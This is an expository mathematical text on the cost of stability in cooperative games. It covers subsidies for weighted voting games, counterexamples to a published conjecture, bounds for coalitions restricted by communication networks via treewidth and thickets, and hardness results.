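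The ceiling can be much lower if no coalition smaller than N can earn more than a share θ of the joint value. In the proof, each coalition then contributes at most θ·v(N) times its weight, so CoS× is at most the larger of θ√n and 1. For 25 firms, the general ceiling is 5, but it falls to 1.5 if no smaller group can earn more than 30% of what all 25 earn together. If no smaller group can earn more than 20%, the firms need no subsidy.

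Another sharper bound uses the least core value, the smallest exit penalty that would make some division of v(N) stable without a subsidy. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the subsidy in a superadditive game is at most √n times this penalty. If 16 firms earn 100 together and a penalty of 5 would be enough, the subsidy is at most 20, compared with 300 under the general bound. Limits on who can form a coalition with whom may also lower the bound, depending on the treewidth of the network that connects the members.

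Tests on a cost-sharing problem also suggest that worst cases can be far from typical. In a Steiner tree game, users share the cost of the cheapest network that links them to a source, and the network may run through the sites of non-users. Bachrach and colleagues mention a method by Jain and Vazirani that stably recovers half of the cost and prevents groups of users from gaining by misreporting what the service is worth to them. A method by Skorin-Kapov without this protection recovered at least 92% of the cost in every test case. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods meet different requirements and test results don't guarantee the same recovery on other networks. Still, in every test case, a payer who had budgeted for half the cost would have needed to cover at most 8% of the cost.

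## Weighted voting games

A weighted voting game gives each player a weight and sets a quota. A coalition wins a prize worth 1 if its total weight reaches the quota, and earns nothing otherwise. In the game [5, 4, 3, 1; 9], for example, the quota is 9, so the players with weights 5 and 4 win together, while those with weights 4, 3 and 1 fall one short. Weights can represent votes, which often differ among the shareholders in a company or the parties in a parliament. They can also represent resources, such as the machines that each firm could contribute to a task.

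A weighted voting game is superadditive exactly when no two disjoint coalitions can both win. Any quota above half of the total weight guarantees this. In superadditive weighted voting games, the total payoff needed for stability is less than twice the prize, however many players there are. For superadditive games in general, the upper bound grows with √n, where n is the number of players.

### Equal weights

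If all n players have the same weight w, a coalition wins when it has at least k = ⌈q/w⌉ members, where q is the quota and the brackets mean rounding up. Value per member is then highest in a coalition of exactly k, so the formula for interchangeable players gives

CoS× = n/⌈q/w⌉

Bachrach and colleagues prove this using only n of the winning coalitions, the runs of k neighbours when the players sit around a table. Each player belongs to k of these runs, so giving each run a weight of 1/k is balanced, and the weights add up to n/k. Paying every player 1/k also costs n/k in total and gives each winning coalition at least 1.

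For a board of nine equal members that divides a prize of $90 million, the formula gives the following subsidies:

| Members needed to win | CoS× | Subsidy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 72 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 45 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 25.7 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

A higher threshold lowers the subsidy needed to keep the board together because fewer subgroups can win the prize without the other members. If four members were enough to win, two separate groups could both win, and the game would no longer be superadditive.

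### Veto players and the smallest possible subsidy

A group needs no subsidy exactly when some player has a veto, meaning that the others cannot reach the quota without that player. Checking this takes at most n subtractions, one for each player. In [5, 4, 3, 1; 9], the total weight is 13. Without the player with 5 votes, the others have 8, so that player has a veto and the group needs no subsidy. The player with 4 votes has no veto, because the others have exactly 9 and still win.

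The player with 5 votes is the only veto player and so takes the whole prize, and no subsidy is necessary. The other three get nothing, so having 4 votes is worth no more than having 1. If the quota rises to 10, the player with 4 votes also has a veto, and these two can divide the prize between them in any way.

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are veto players. A substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Leaving abstentions aside, this rule is a weighted voting game with a quota of 39, in which each permanent member has a weight of 7 and each of the other ten members has a weight of 1. The total weight is 45, so the Council has only 38 without one of its permanent members. If the Council had a prize to divide, the permanent members could keep all of it, and the Council would need no subsidy.

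If nobody has a veto, every coalition of n − 1 players wins. If each of these n coalitions gets a weight of 1/(n − 1), the weights are balanced, because each player belongs to n − 1 of the coalitions, and they add up to n/(n − 1). The subsidy is therefore at least 1/(n − 1) of the prize. This proof does not use the voting weights, so it holds for every simple game without a veto player. The bound is tight, because a group of n equal members in which winning takes n − 1 votes needs exactly this subsidy. Bachrach and colleagues give this example but state only the slightly weaker bound of 1/n as a general result.

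A group of five thus needs either no subsidy or at least a quarter of the prize, so a small change to the rules can make a large difference. If the quota in [5, 4, 3, 1; 9] falls by one vote to 8, the players with 4, 3 and 1 votes can win together, and nobody has a veto any more. The player with 5 votes can also win with either the player who has 4 or the player who has 3. Each of these three coalitions must receive at least 1. No player belongs to more than two of them, so adding the three conditions shows that twice the total payment must be at least 3. Paying ½ to each of the three largest players is enough, so the subsidy rises from nothing to half the prize.

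### Why the total stays below twice the prize

Suppose a weighted voting game with quota q is superadditive. If one player can reach the quota alone, no coalition without that player wins, so the player has a veto and the grand coalition needs no subsidy. Otherwise, paying each player their weight divided by q gives every winning coalition at least 1, so the payments are stable. They total w(N)/q, where w(N) is the combined weight of all players. This total is less than 2 if q is more than half of w(N).

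However, a game can be superadditive even if its quota is lower. In [3, 3, 3; 4], any two players win and no single player does, so two disjoint coalitions can never both win. If each player is paid their weight divided by the quota, each receives ¾ and the payments total 2¼.

Bachrach and colleagues solve this by reducing one payment. Let S be the winning coalition with the lowest total weight, and let j be its lightest member. Everyone except j still receives weight over quota, while j receives only what S needs to reach exactly 1:

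p_j = 1 − w(S without j)/q

A winning coalition without j receives at least 1, as before. A winning coalition R that includes j weighs at least as much as S, so the other members of R weigh at least as much as the other members of S, and R also receives at least 1. The payments are therefore stable.

The players in S receive exactly 1 in total. Because S wins and the game is superadditive, the players outside S form a losing coalition, so their combined weight is less than q and their payments add up to less than 1. The total payment is therefore less than 2.

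In [3, 3, 3; 4], the payments are ¼, ¾ and ¾, or 1¾ in total. A simpler adjustment, which never costs more, is to pay each player their weight divided by w(S), where S is the lightest winning coalition. These payments are also stable, because raising the quota to w(S) does not change which coalitions win, and the same argument shows that they total less than 2. In [3, 3, 3; 4], w(S) is 6, so each player receives ½. The total of 1½ is the minimum for this game.

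The bound also shows that some voting rules cannot be expressed by weights. The seven firms of the Fano plane must be paid 7/3 of their joint value to stay together, which exceeds the bound, so no weights and quota can describe which of their coalitions win.

The converse also holds for constant-sum games, in which exactly one side wins however the players are split in two. If some stable payments total less than 2, they can serve as voting weights with a quota of 1. Every winning coalition receives at least 1. When a coalition loses, the players outside it win and receive at least 1, which leaves less than 1 for the losing coalition. A constant-sum game therefore has voting weights exactly when its CoS× is less than 2.

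Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, measure how close a simple game is to having such weights. They look for weights that sum to 1 and make the heaviest losing coalition exceed the lightest winning coalition by as little as possible. They call this smallest excess ε*, and it is negative when the game is a weighted voting game. For constant-sum games, they show that ε* = 1 − 2m, where m is the largest share of the total that some choice of weights guarantees to every winning coalition. If the weights are payments, every winning coalition receives at least 1 once the total is 1/m, so

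CoS× = 1/m = 2/(1 − ε*)

In a majority vote among nine equal members, the smallest winning coalition has 5/9 of the weight and the largest losing coalition has 4/9. The excess is −1/9, and the formula gives 9/5, which matches the table. CoS× gets closer to 2 as the gap between these two weights shrinks.

### A game that costs more than equal weights

Simple majority voting among n equal members, where n is odd, has a CoS× of 2 − 2/(n + 1). In their 2018 article, Bachrach and colleagues conjecture that no superadditive weighted voting game with n players has a higher CoS×. The conjecture is true for three players but false for four.

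The counterexample is [2, 1, 1, 1; 3], in which one large party has two votes and three small parties have one each. *On α-roughly weighted games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2011) lists its minimal winning coalitions as the large party with any one small party, and all three small parties together. Any two of these coalitions share a party, so the game is superadditive.

These coalitions produce the worst case for four players, a CoS× of 5/3, with ⅔ going to the large party and ⅓ to each small one. The conjectured maximum for four players is only 2 − 2/5 = 8/5.

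If the parties divide a prize of $90 million, they need a subsidy of $60 million, which exceeds the conjectured limit of $54 million. Four equal parties, any three of which could win, would need a subsidy of only $30 million.

The same construction works for any larger number of players. In [n − 2, 1, …, 1; n − 1], a leader wins with any one follower, and the n − 1 followers can win without the leader. The following payments and balanced weights have the same total:

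- Pay the leader (n − 2)/(n − 1) and each follower 1/(n − 1).
- Put a weight of 1/(n − 1) on each coalition of the leader and one follower, and (n − 2)/(n − 1) on the coalition of all followers.

Both sums are (2n − 3)/(n − 1), so

CoS× = 2 − 1/(n − 1)

When n is more than 3, this is higher than 2 − 2/(n + 1), so the conjecture as printed fails. This failure does not affect the theorem that the total is below 2.

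With more than four players, games with other weights can require a larger subsidy than games with a single leader. Among five-player superadditive games, the weighted voting game [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5] requires the largest total payout, 9/5.

In the six-player game [5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1; 9], the smallest stable total payment is 17/9. Paying each player their weight divided by the quota is stable and adds up to this total. If the players are numbered from heaviest to lightest, the coalitions 12, 136, 145, 234, 235 and 2456 each have exactly nine votes. Giving these coalitions balancing weights of 1/9, 5/9, 3/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, which add up to 17/9, shows that no smaller total payment is stable.

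| Players | Conjectured maximum | One leader | A more expensive weighted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.600 | 1.667 | none |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.750 | [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5]: 1.800 |
| 6 | 1.714 | 1.800 | [5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1; 9]: 1.889 |
| 7 | 1.750 | 1.833 | [8, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1; 13]: 1.923 |

A theorem by Bezalel Peleg explains most of these figures. It applies to constant-sum games with homogeneous weights, where every coalition that needs all its members to win weighs exactly the quota, q. According to *K-Fibonacci sequences and minimal winning quota in Parsimonious game* (2014), the smallest whole-number weights of such a game add up to 2q − 1. *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011) reports that Peleg proved these weights are proportional to the game's nucleolus, the division of the prize that makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the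 next largest, and so on.

No division of the prize can therefore guarantee every winning coalition more than q/(2q − 1). Raising this share to 1 takes a total of (2q − 1)/q, so CoS× = 2 − 1/q. The quota q is (n + 1)/2 with equal weights and an odd number of players, and n − 1 with one leader. It reaches 13 in the seven-player game in the table, whose weights are Fibonacci numbers. The same pattern gives a quota of 55 for ten players, which raises the total needed to about 1.98 times the prize.

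However, the total payment depends on which weights are used to represent the game. Freixas and Kurz point out that [3, 2, 1, 1; 4] has the same winning coalitions as [2, 1, 1, 1; 3]. Dividing each weight in the first representation by its quota gives payments of ¾, ½, ¼ and ¼, which are stable but total 7/4, compared with 5/3 for the second. The second party receives twice as much as the third and fourth, although all three have the same power.

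This problem tends to disappear in large bodies. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2013) replaces each voter with several voters of the same weight and raises the quota in proportion. Once there are enough copies, the nucleolus is proportional to the weights, whatever the original game was. If some coalition meets the quota exactly, CoS× is w(N)/q. A large assembly of this kind that decides by a two-thirds majority needs about one and a half times the prize to stay together, even if its members have different weights.

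### Finding the subsidy when weights are large

Checking for a veto player is easy, but calculating the exact subsidy may be hard. Bachrach and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete when the players' weights can be large whole numbers. If the subsidy is too small, there is always a short proof of this that uses balanced weights on at most n coalitions. However, no polynomial-time algorithm decides every case unless P = NP.

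The proof uses a well-known hard problem called Partition, in which we are given a list of whole numbers that add up to 2K and must decide whether some of them add up to exactly K. The numbers become the voting weights in a game with quota K, and the question becomes whether a subsidy of (K − 1)/(K + 1) is enough. With that subsidy, the players would have 2K/(K + 1) to divide, which is slightly less than 2.

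If the numbers can be split evenly, two separate coalitions win, so stability requires total payments of at least 2 and the subsidy is too small. If they cannot, no coalition weighs exactly K, so every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying each player their weight divided by K + 1 is then stable and uses exactly the money available. An algorithm that could always tell whether a subsidy is large enough would therefore also solve Partition.

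For example, the numbers 5, 3 and 2 add up to 10, so K is 5. They split evenly into 5 and 3 + 2, so a subsidy of 4/6 is not enough. The numbers 4, 4 and 2 also add up to 10 but cannot be split evenly, so payments of 4/6, 4/6 and 2/6 are stable.

The game in this proof is not superadditive when an even split exists, so the proof alone does not show that the calculation is still hard for games known to be superadditive.

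If the weights are small whole numbers, a method called dynamic programming makes the calculation practical. For a proposed set of payoffs, it finds the lowest-paid winning coalition without listing all coalitions. Let X(i, w) be the smallest total payoff of any coalition that has weight w and contains only players from the first i. The next player either stays out or joins, so

X(i + 1, w) = min{X(i, w), p_{i+1} + X(i, w − w_{i+1})}

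In the completed table, the smallest entry for a weight of at least q is the payoff of the lowest-paid winning coalition. If this is less than 1, the proposal is unstable. For example, if the large party in [2, 1, 1, 1; 3] receives ½ and each small party receives ⅓, the smallest such entry is 5/6. This is the combined payoff of the large party and one small party, so these two would leave.

This test is the separation oracle that the ellipsoid method needs to find the smallest subsidy. For 100 players with a total weight of 1,000, the table has about 100,000 entries, while there are about 10^30 coalitions. But if the weights are shareholdings in the billions, the table is too large.

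For such cases, Bachrach and colleagues give an approximation scheme that finds a sufficient subsidy at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above 0. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of players, the number of digits in the weights and 1/ε. It tries higher and higher totals, each one small step s above the last, and works as follows:

1. For each total, the ellipsoid method proposes payoffs, and the scheme rounds each one up to a multiple of s/n. This adds at most s to the total.
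2. The rounded payoffs have only a limited number of possible values. A version of the dynamic program can therefore organise its table by payoff instead of weight, so large weights no longer make the table larger.
3. If a winning coalition receives less than 1 even after rounding up, it also received less than 1 before, and the ellipsoid method continues with this constraint.
4. If no such coalition exists, the rounded payoffs are stable and the search ends.

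The result is at most two steps above the true minimum. Bounding this error as a percentage of the subsidy requires a lower bound on the subsidy, which is available for groups without a veto player. With 51 players and no veto player, the subsidy is at least 1/50 of the prize, so an error of 0.002 of the prize is at most 10% of the subsidy.

A payer can avoid running an algorithm by giving each player the smaller of 1 and the player's weight divided by the quota. These payments are always stable, because a winning coalition either contains a player who receives 1 or receives its total weight divided by the quota, which is at least 1. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the total payment is at most twice the minimum needed for stability, even if the game is not superadditive.

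In the proof, each player who can win alone receives 1, as any stable arrangement requires. The other players form groups, each adding one member at a time until it reaches the quota, q. Each group weighs less than 2q, so it receives less than 2 under the rule, while stability requires at least 1. The players left over may be unable to reach the quota together. If they and the heaviest group weigh at most 2q in total, they all receive at most 2 combined, while stability requires at least 1 for that group alone.

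If the heaviest group and the leftover players together weigh more than 2q, they can be divided into three parts: the last player to join the heaviest group, the rest of that group, and the leftover players. Any two of these parts can win, just as any two of the three developers could earn 80, so the three parts need at least 3/2 in total, and the rule pays them less than 3. If no group reaches the quota, some player must be able to win alone, and the leftover players receive less than the 1 that this player receives.

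The guarantee covers total pay, not the subsidy. In their 2009 paper, Bachrach and colleagues use two players just short of the quota to show that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered. In [99, 99; 100], for example, both players have a veto, so no subsidy is needed, but the rule pays each of them 0.99 and so requires a subsidy of 0.98 of the prize. Dividing each player's weight by that of the lightest winning coalition, here 198, would avoid this waste. But with large weights, finding that coalition is hard, because finding it would also settle whether some of the numbers in Partition add up to exactly K.

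## When members can only leave with those they can talk to

In a weighted voting game, any coalition with enough weight can leave, even if its members have never met. In practice, people must agree on a plan before they leave together, and some may be in contact only through others who would rather stay. The payer doesn't have to satisfy coalitions that cannot form, so limits on communication can lower the subsidy but never raise it.

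Roger Myerson modelled such limits in 1977 with an interaction network, in which a link joins any two players who can communicate directly. A coalition can form only if it is connected, meaning all its members can reach each other through links between members. A connected coalition keeps its value v(S), and every other coalition has value 0.

Suppose developers A and C both talk to B but not to each other. A and B could earn 80 without C, and B and C could earn 80 without A, but A and C could not leave as a pair. Dividing the 100 so that A gets 20, B gets 60 and C gets 20 gives each pair that could leave 80, so neither gains by leaving and the subsidy falls from 20 to 0. If A and C begin to talk, the subsidy returns to 20.

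The bounds below are on the relative cost of stability, which is the ratio of the total payment to the value of the most valuable partition into connected groups. In a superadditive game on a connected network, that partition is the grand coalition, and the ratio is CoS×.

### Trees need no subsidy

A tree is a connected network without cycles, so only one route connects any two players. Le Breton, Owen and Weber proved in 1992 that a superadditive game on a tree always has a nonempty core. Meir, Zick and colleagues report in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* that Gabrielle Demange reproduced this result in 2004 and added an efficient way to find a stable division.

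Her method chooses any player as the root and works from the leaves towards it. Each player i receives

x_i = max [v(S) − x(S without i)]

where the maximum is over all connected coalitions S in which i is the member closest to the root. This is the least that satisfies all of these coalitions, given what the players further down already receive.

For example, take the six-player game in which coalitions of one to six members earn 0, 20, 45, 100, 110 and 120. It needs a subsidy of 30 if everyone can talk to everyone. Now put player 6 at the root, with player 4 below 6, players 3 and 5 below 4, and players 1 and 2 below 3:

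1. Players 1, 2 and 5 are leaves and earn 0 alone, so they receive 0.
2. Player 3 could earn 45 with players 1 and 2, who receive nothing, so player 3 receives 45.
3. Player 4 could earn 110 with players 1, 2, 3 and 5, who receive 45 in total, so player 4 receives 65. No smaller group would justify more.
4. All six players earn 120 and the other five receive 110, so player 6 receives 10.

The payments add up to 120, so no subsidy is needed. Players 3 and 4 receive most of the money because large groups cannot form without them. If player 4 were the root, player 4 would receive the 10 that now goes to player 6, and the payments would still be stable.

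Every connected coalition has one member closest to the root, and the payment to that member ensures that the coalition receives at least its value. The total payment never exceeds v(N) because the players can be divided into coalitions that each receive exactly their value, and in a superadditive game those values sum to at most v(N). The root's payment gives some coalition containing the root exactly its value. Removing that coalition leaves complete branches of the tree, and the payment to the top player of each branch again gives some coalition in that branch exactly its value. Repeating this step down the tree places every player in one such coalition.

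*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (Bousquet, Li and Vetta, 2018) notes that only forests, which are networks of one or more separate trees, are stable whatever the coalitions earn. Any other network contains a cycle, which can be cut into three stretches. Any two stretches form a connected group, so if every such pair can earn the whole joint value, the players have the same problem as the three developers and need 1.5 times that value.

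If a network has a single cycle, stability never requires paying out more than twice the joint value, v(N). Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia prove this in *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* by paying v(N) to one player on the cycle, which satisfies every coalition that contains this player. The other players form one or more trees, and a total of v(N) is enough for them. By the same argument, if removing m players leaves only trees, the total required is at most m + 1 times v(N).

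Majority voting on a ring comes close to this limit. The smallest majorities that matter for the cost are runs of neighbours, and every such run is connected on a ring. When the number of players n is odd, stability therefore requires 2n/(n + 1) times the joint value, the same as without a network. For 101 players, that is about 1.98 times the joint value.

### Measuring how far a network is from a tree

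A tree decomposition arranges sets of players, usually called bags, in a tree. It must meet three conditions:

- Every player is in at least one bag.
- Any two linked players are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain a given player form a connected part of the tree.

For five firms linked in a ring, 1–2–3–4–5–1, the bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5}, arranged in a row, are enough. Every two linked firms share a bag. Firm 1 is in all three bags, firm 3 is in the first two, and firm 4 is in the last two.

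The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The ring has treewidth 2. A tree has treewidth 1, because each link can be its own bag. If all n players can talk to each other, the treewidth is n − 1. A grid with k rows and k columns has treewidth k.

The bags containing at least one member of a connected coalition also form a connected part of the tree, because any two linked members share a bag. The payer can therefore satisfy many coalitions at once by paying everyone in a well-chosen bag.

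### Why treewidth plus one is enough

The proof is shortest for a superadditive simple game. Any two winning coalitions in such a game share a player, so some bag contains members of both. Meir, Zick and colleagues, in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games with Restricted Interaction*, then use a theorem about trees to show that a single bag contains a member of every winning coalition.

To find a bag that contains a member of every winning coalition, choose a root bag and take the winning coalition whose topmost bag is farthest from the root. Every other winning coalition touches a bag at or below that topmost bag, and its own topmost bag is no farther from the root, so it must have a member in the chosen coalition's topmost bag. Paying 1 to each player in this bag therefore gives every winning coalition at least 1. If the treewidth is k, the bag has at most k + 1 players, so the payments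 total at most k + 1.

If a simple game is not superadditive, several separate coalitions may win at once, and one bag may not be enough. Meir and colleagues handle this case with the following algorithm:

1. Choose a root and visit the bags from the leaves upwards.
2. At each bag, check whether the remaining players in it and in the bags below include a connected winning coalition.
3. If they do, pay 1 to each remaining player in the bag, then remove all players in this bag and the bags below.

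Suppose a winning coalition S received nothing, and consider the bag at which the algorithm first removed a member of S. That bag contains no member of S, since the algorithm would have paid any such member 1. All the bags containing members of S must therefore lie below it. The algorithm visited the topmost of these earlier, while all of S was still present, so it would have found a winning coalition there and paid 1 to at least one member of S, which is a contradiction.

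Each round of payments also removes at least one entire winning coalition. These coalitions are disjoint, so the number of rounds is at most the value of the best partition. Each round pays out at most k + 1, so the total payment is at most k + 1 times that value.

For games with more than two values, Meir and colleagues remove one layer of value at a time. They take the smallest positive coalition value, ε, and define a simple game in which every coalition of positive value wins ε. After paying the members in this game, they subtract what each coalition's members received from its value, and repeat. The printed proof assumes at one point that part of a winning coalition also wins, which need not be true, but Bousquet and colleagues prove the same bound without this assumption.

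Their rule also visits the bags from the leaves upwards. At each bag, it finds the largest amount r that any coalition with this as its topmost bag still lacks. It then pays r to every player in the bag, which satisfies all of these coalitions because each has a member there. The total payment is at most k + 1 times the sum of the amounts r.

We still have to show that this sum is at most the value of the best partition. Starting from the root, we take the first bag with a positive r and choose the coalition that was short by r there. In every bag this coalition touches, one of its members received that bag's r, so the coalition's value is at least the sum of r over those bags. We then set those bags aside and repeat with the next remaining bag. No two of the chosen coalitions touch the same bag, so they are disjoint and can form in a single partition.

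Combined with the general ceiling, this means that stabilizing a superadditive game with n players never takes more than its joint value multiplied by k + 1 or √n, whichever is smaller. For 100 members on a network of treewidth 2, the limit is 3 times the joint value instead of 10.

The bound also applies when everyone can talk but groups without a link between them gain nothing by working together. In some games, for example, each link has a value and a coalition earns the total value of the links inside it. A disconnected coalition then earns only what its connected parts earn separately, so payments that satisfy the parts also satisfy the whole. Matching games have the same property.

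### Twenty-four players who need three times the joint value

Meir and colleagues show that the bound of k + 1 cannot be lowered for any treewidth k of 2 or more. Their example for treewidth 2 has three hubs and 21 other players. Each pair of hubs has seven of these players linked to both, and there are no other links. One bag contains the three hubs, and each of the other 21 bags contains one of the other players and the two hubs linked to it.

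Each group of seven contacts forms a Fano plane, which has seven lines of three players, and any two lines share a player. A hub wins together with one line from each of its two groups, which makes a coalition of seven. Any two winning coalitions share a player, because they either have the same hub or both contain a line from the group between their hubs. The game is therefore superadditive.

Paying 1 to each hub is stable and costs 3. To see that nothing cheaper works, let h be one hub's payoff and g the total payoff of its 14 contacts. Each contact is on three of the seven lines in its group, so the contacts in this hub's winning coalitions receive 3g/7 on average. Stability therefore requires

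h + 3g/7 ≥ 1

Adding this condition for all three hubs counts every contact twice. The hubs' total pay plus 6/7 of the contacts' total pay must be at least 3, so the total pay of all players must also be at least 3. If the 24 players earn 90 as a group, keeping them together takes a subsidy of 180.

Treewidth 1 thus guarantees stability without a subsidy, while with treewidth 2 the subsidy may be as much as twice the joint value. The number of cycles also matters, since a network with a single cycle has treewidth 2 but never needs a subsidy larger than the joint value.

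Meir and colleagues also consider decompositions whose bags lie in a single row. The smallest width of such a decomposition is the pathwidth, and they prove that the ratio never exceeds it. A ring has pathwidth 2, which gives the limit of 2 again. The 24-player network has pathwidth 3 and needs a ratio of exactly 3. But pathwidth is never below treewidth and often higher, so this bound improves on k + 1 only when the two are equal.

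### Few contacts per member do not help

The subsidy ratio can exceed the largest number of contacts that any player has. Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia conjectured that it could not, but the later paper on interaction networks disproves this with a three-dimensional grid, where nobody has more than six contacts.

The construction starts from any superadditive simple game with a high cost of stability, such as one built from a large projective plane. It replaces each player with a cube of grid points and joins each pair of cubes by a path of grid points, with no two paths meeting. Each of these points is a player in the new game. A winning coalition of the old game becomes the union of its members' cubes and the paths between them. This union is connected. Any two winning coalitions still share a cube, so the new game is superadditive.

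The new game costs at least as much to stabilize as the original. Given stable payments on the grid, suppose each original player receives the total paid to their cube plus half the total paid to each path that ends there. Every original winning coalition then receives at least as much as its counterpart on the grid, and the overall total is the same. Projective planes can make the original cost as high as we like, so limiting each player to six contacts puts no upper bound on the cost.

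For an original game with n players, this construction needs on the order of n⁶ grid points. Bousquet and colleagues make the same point with a simpler game in which each player has at most four contacts. Place k² players in a square grid, and let coalition i be everyone in row i or column i. Coalitions i and j share the player where row i crosses column j, so they cannot both win separately. Each player is in at most two of these k coalitions, so adding up the coalitions' conditions shows that the total payment must be at least k/2. One hundred players in a ten-by-ten grid therefore need a total payment of at least five times their joint value.

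### Thickets and vines

Bousquet and colleagues replace treewidth with a measure that fits these games more closely. A thicket is a collection of connected groups in which every two groups share a player. Its hitting size is the smallest number of players needed to have at least one from every group. The thicket number of a network is the largest hitting size of any thicket in it.

Treewidth has a similar description in terms of brambles, in which every two groups either share a player or have a link between them. Seymour and Thomas proved that treewidth is one less than the bramble number, which is the largest hitting size of any bramble. (The preprint by Bousquet and colleagues misprints this relation.) Two groups that are linked but share no player can both leave at once, so the cost of stability depends on thickets.

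A vine decomposition is like a tree decomposition, except that two linked players may be in neighbouring bags instead of the same one. Its width is the size of its largest bag. The smallest possible width, called the vinewidth, always equals the thicket number. A connected coalition still touches a connected part of the tree, so the payment rule for bags works here too, and the ratio is at most the thicket number.

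For a tree, each player can have a separate bag, so the vinewidth is 1. This gives the exact result for trees, whereas treewidth plus one gives only 2. The payment rule becomes Demange's method. For the ring of five firms, the bags {1}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} in a row give a width of 2. Vines also explain the pathwidth bound. If the bags of a tree decomposition lie in a row and each adds one new player, the overlaps between neighbouring bags can replace the bags themselves, with a separate bag for any player who appears in only one. The largest overlap is at least one player smaller than the largest original bag.

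The thicket number is exactly the worst case when payments must be in whole units. If each pair of the three developers could win a single indivisible prize, two of the developers would each have to receive a whole prize. The total would be 2, the thicket number of a triangle. If payments could be divided, a total of 1.5 would be enough.

With divisible money, the thicket number τ is still an upper limit on the ratio, but it determines the worst case only approximately. Bousquet and colleagues prove that every network has some game with a ratio of at least c·τ^δ, where c and δ are positive constants that do not depend on the network. Their proof uses Chekuri and Chuzhoy's theorem that a network with large treewidth contains a large grid pattern. The exponent δ cannot be more than ½, because when everyone can talk to everyone, the thicket number is about n/2 but the ratio is at most √n. Bousquet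 and colleagues leave the best value of δ as an open question.

The table compares these limits for 100 players. The general ceiling of √n is 10 in every row.

| Network | Treewidth + 1 | Thicket number | Ratio that some game needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 2 | 1.96 |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone linked | 100 | 50 | 9.1 |

The last figure comes from a projective plane with 91 players, plus nine more who contribute nothing. So the general ceiling is the useful one in dense networks, while treewidth and thickets help when the network is sparse and close to a tree.

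### When only small groups can leave

Large groups may struggle to coordinate an exit even if all their members can talk to each other. Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia prove that if only coalitions of at most k members can leave a superadditive game, the ratio is at most the smaller of k and √n.

A greedy rule, which Bousquet and colleagues use in a related proof, shows why k is enough. The rule repeatedly chooses the most valuable coalition of at most k members that does not overlap any already chosen, and pays each of its members the coalition's whole value. Any other small coalition overlaps a chosen one that is worth at least as much, so one of its members already receives enough to satisfy it. Each chosen coalition costs at most k times its value, and the chosen coalitions are disjoint, so together they are worth at most v(N) and the total payment is at most k times v(N).

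If only groups of three or fewer could leave, keeping 100 firms together would take at most three times their joint value instead of ten times. If only groups of up to k firms could leave, the bound would be k times the joint value. For pairs, the exact limit is 1.5 times. For larger k, the bound is close to the worst case, because stabilizing Bachrach and colleagues' projective-plane games with k players on each line takes k − 1 + 1/k times the joint value.

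Members may also be limited to leaving with others from their own group, such as a country or department. The √n bound then applies to each group separately, so the ratio is at most the square root of the size of the largest group. For 100 firms split evenly among ten countries, this bound is about 3.2.

### Low treewidth does not make the subsidy easy to calculate

The relative cost of stability is hard to compute even at treewidth 2, although many hard network problems become easy when the treewidth is small. Meir and colleagues cite a proof of this by Greco and others. They also show that finding the value of the best partition, which is needed to compute the relative cost, is NP-hard at the same treewidth.

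The proof uses the set cover problem, which is deciding whether some M of n given sets can cover a list of items. Each set becomes a player, and two further players, x and y, are linked to all of them. Player x wins with any players whose sets cover every item, and player y wins with any n − M players. Both can win at once exactly when M sets are enough. The bags {x, y, i}, one for each set i, form a tree decomposition of width 2, so the problem is hard even when the treewidth is low.

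Computing the treewidth is also NP-hard, but a payer who only wants an upper bound does not need its exact value. Any tree decomposition, even one drawn by hand, gives a valid bound, and the payer can draw one without knowing what any coalition could earn.

Treewidth does help with computation if coalitions are also small. In *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2014) study players who divide whole units of a resource among several projects. If coalitions are small and reactions to a departure are limited in scope, their algorithms find stable outcomes in time polynomial in n and W^k, where W is the largest amount of the resource any player holds and k is the treewidth.

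## Flow, matching and shared-infrastructure games

The three developers need a subsidy of 20 because they would earn 120 if they could split their time among pairs, but earn at most 100 when each must join a single team. In every superadditive game, the best total is v(N) if balanced weights must be whole numbers and v(N) + CoS+ if they can be fractions. CoS× is therefore an integrality gap, the ratio of an optimization problem's best fractional value to its best whole-number value.

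This only restates the closed formula for CoS×, because the problem has a variable for every coalition. It becomes useful when a much smaller problem determines what each coalition can earn, such as how to route goods through pipes or whom to pair with whom. If we allow fractional solutions, the smaller problem is a linear program, and its dual puts a price on each limited resource. Suppose each resource belongs to one player, and the payer gives each player the total price of their resources. No coalition can earn more than the total price of its resources, so these payments are stable. They add up to the fractional optimum, so the subsidy is at most the difference between the fractional and whole-number optimums.

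The subsidy equals this difference if stability implies every constraint in the dual program. These constraints require the resources used in each activity to cost at least what the activity earns. If the activity uses up everything its participants own, they could carry it out by themselves and would demand that amount anyway. If they have capacity left over, a smaller subsidy may be enough.

### Flow through links that players own

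Suppose each cable in a network belongs to a different player, and a coalition's value is its maximum flow, the most data it can send from a source to a destination through its own cables. A cut is a set of cables that includes at least one from every route between the source and the destination. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

The flow game never needs a subsidy. A stable division of the earnings gives each cable in a minimum cut its capacity and gives the other cables nothing. Anything a coalition sends must cross the cut on cables it owns, so it cannot send more than it is paid. These payments add up to the capacity of the cut, which is what all the players earn together.

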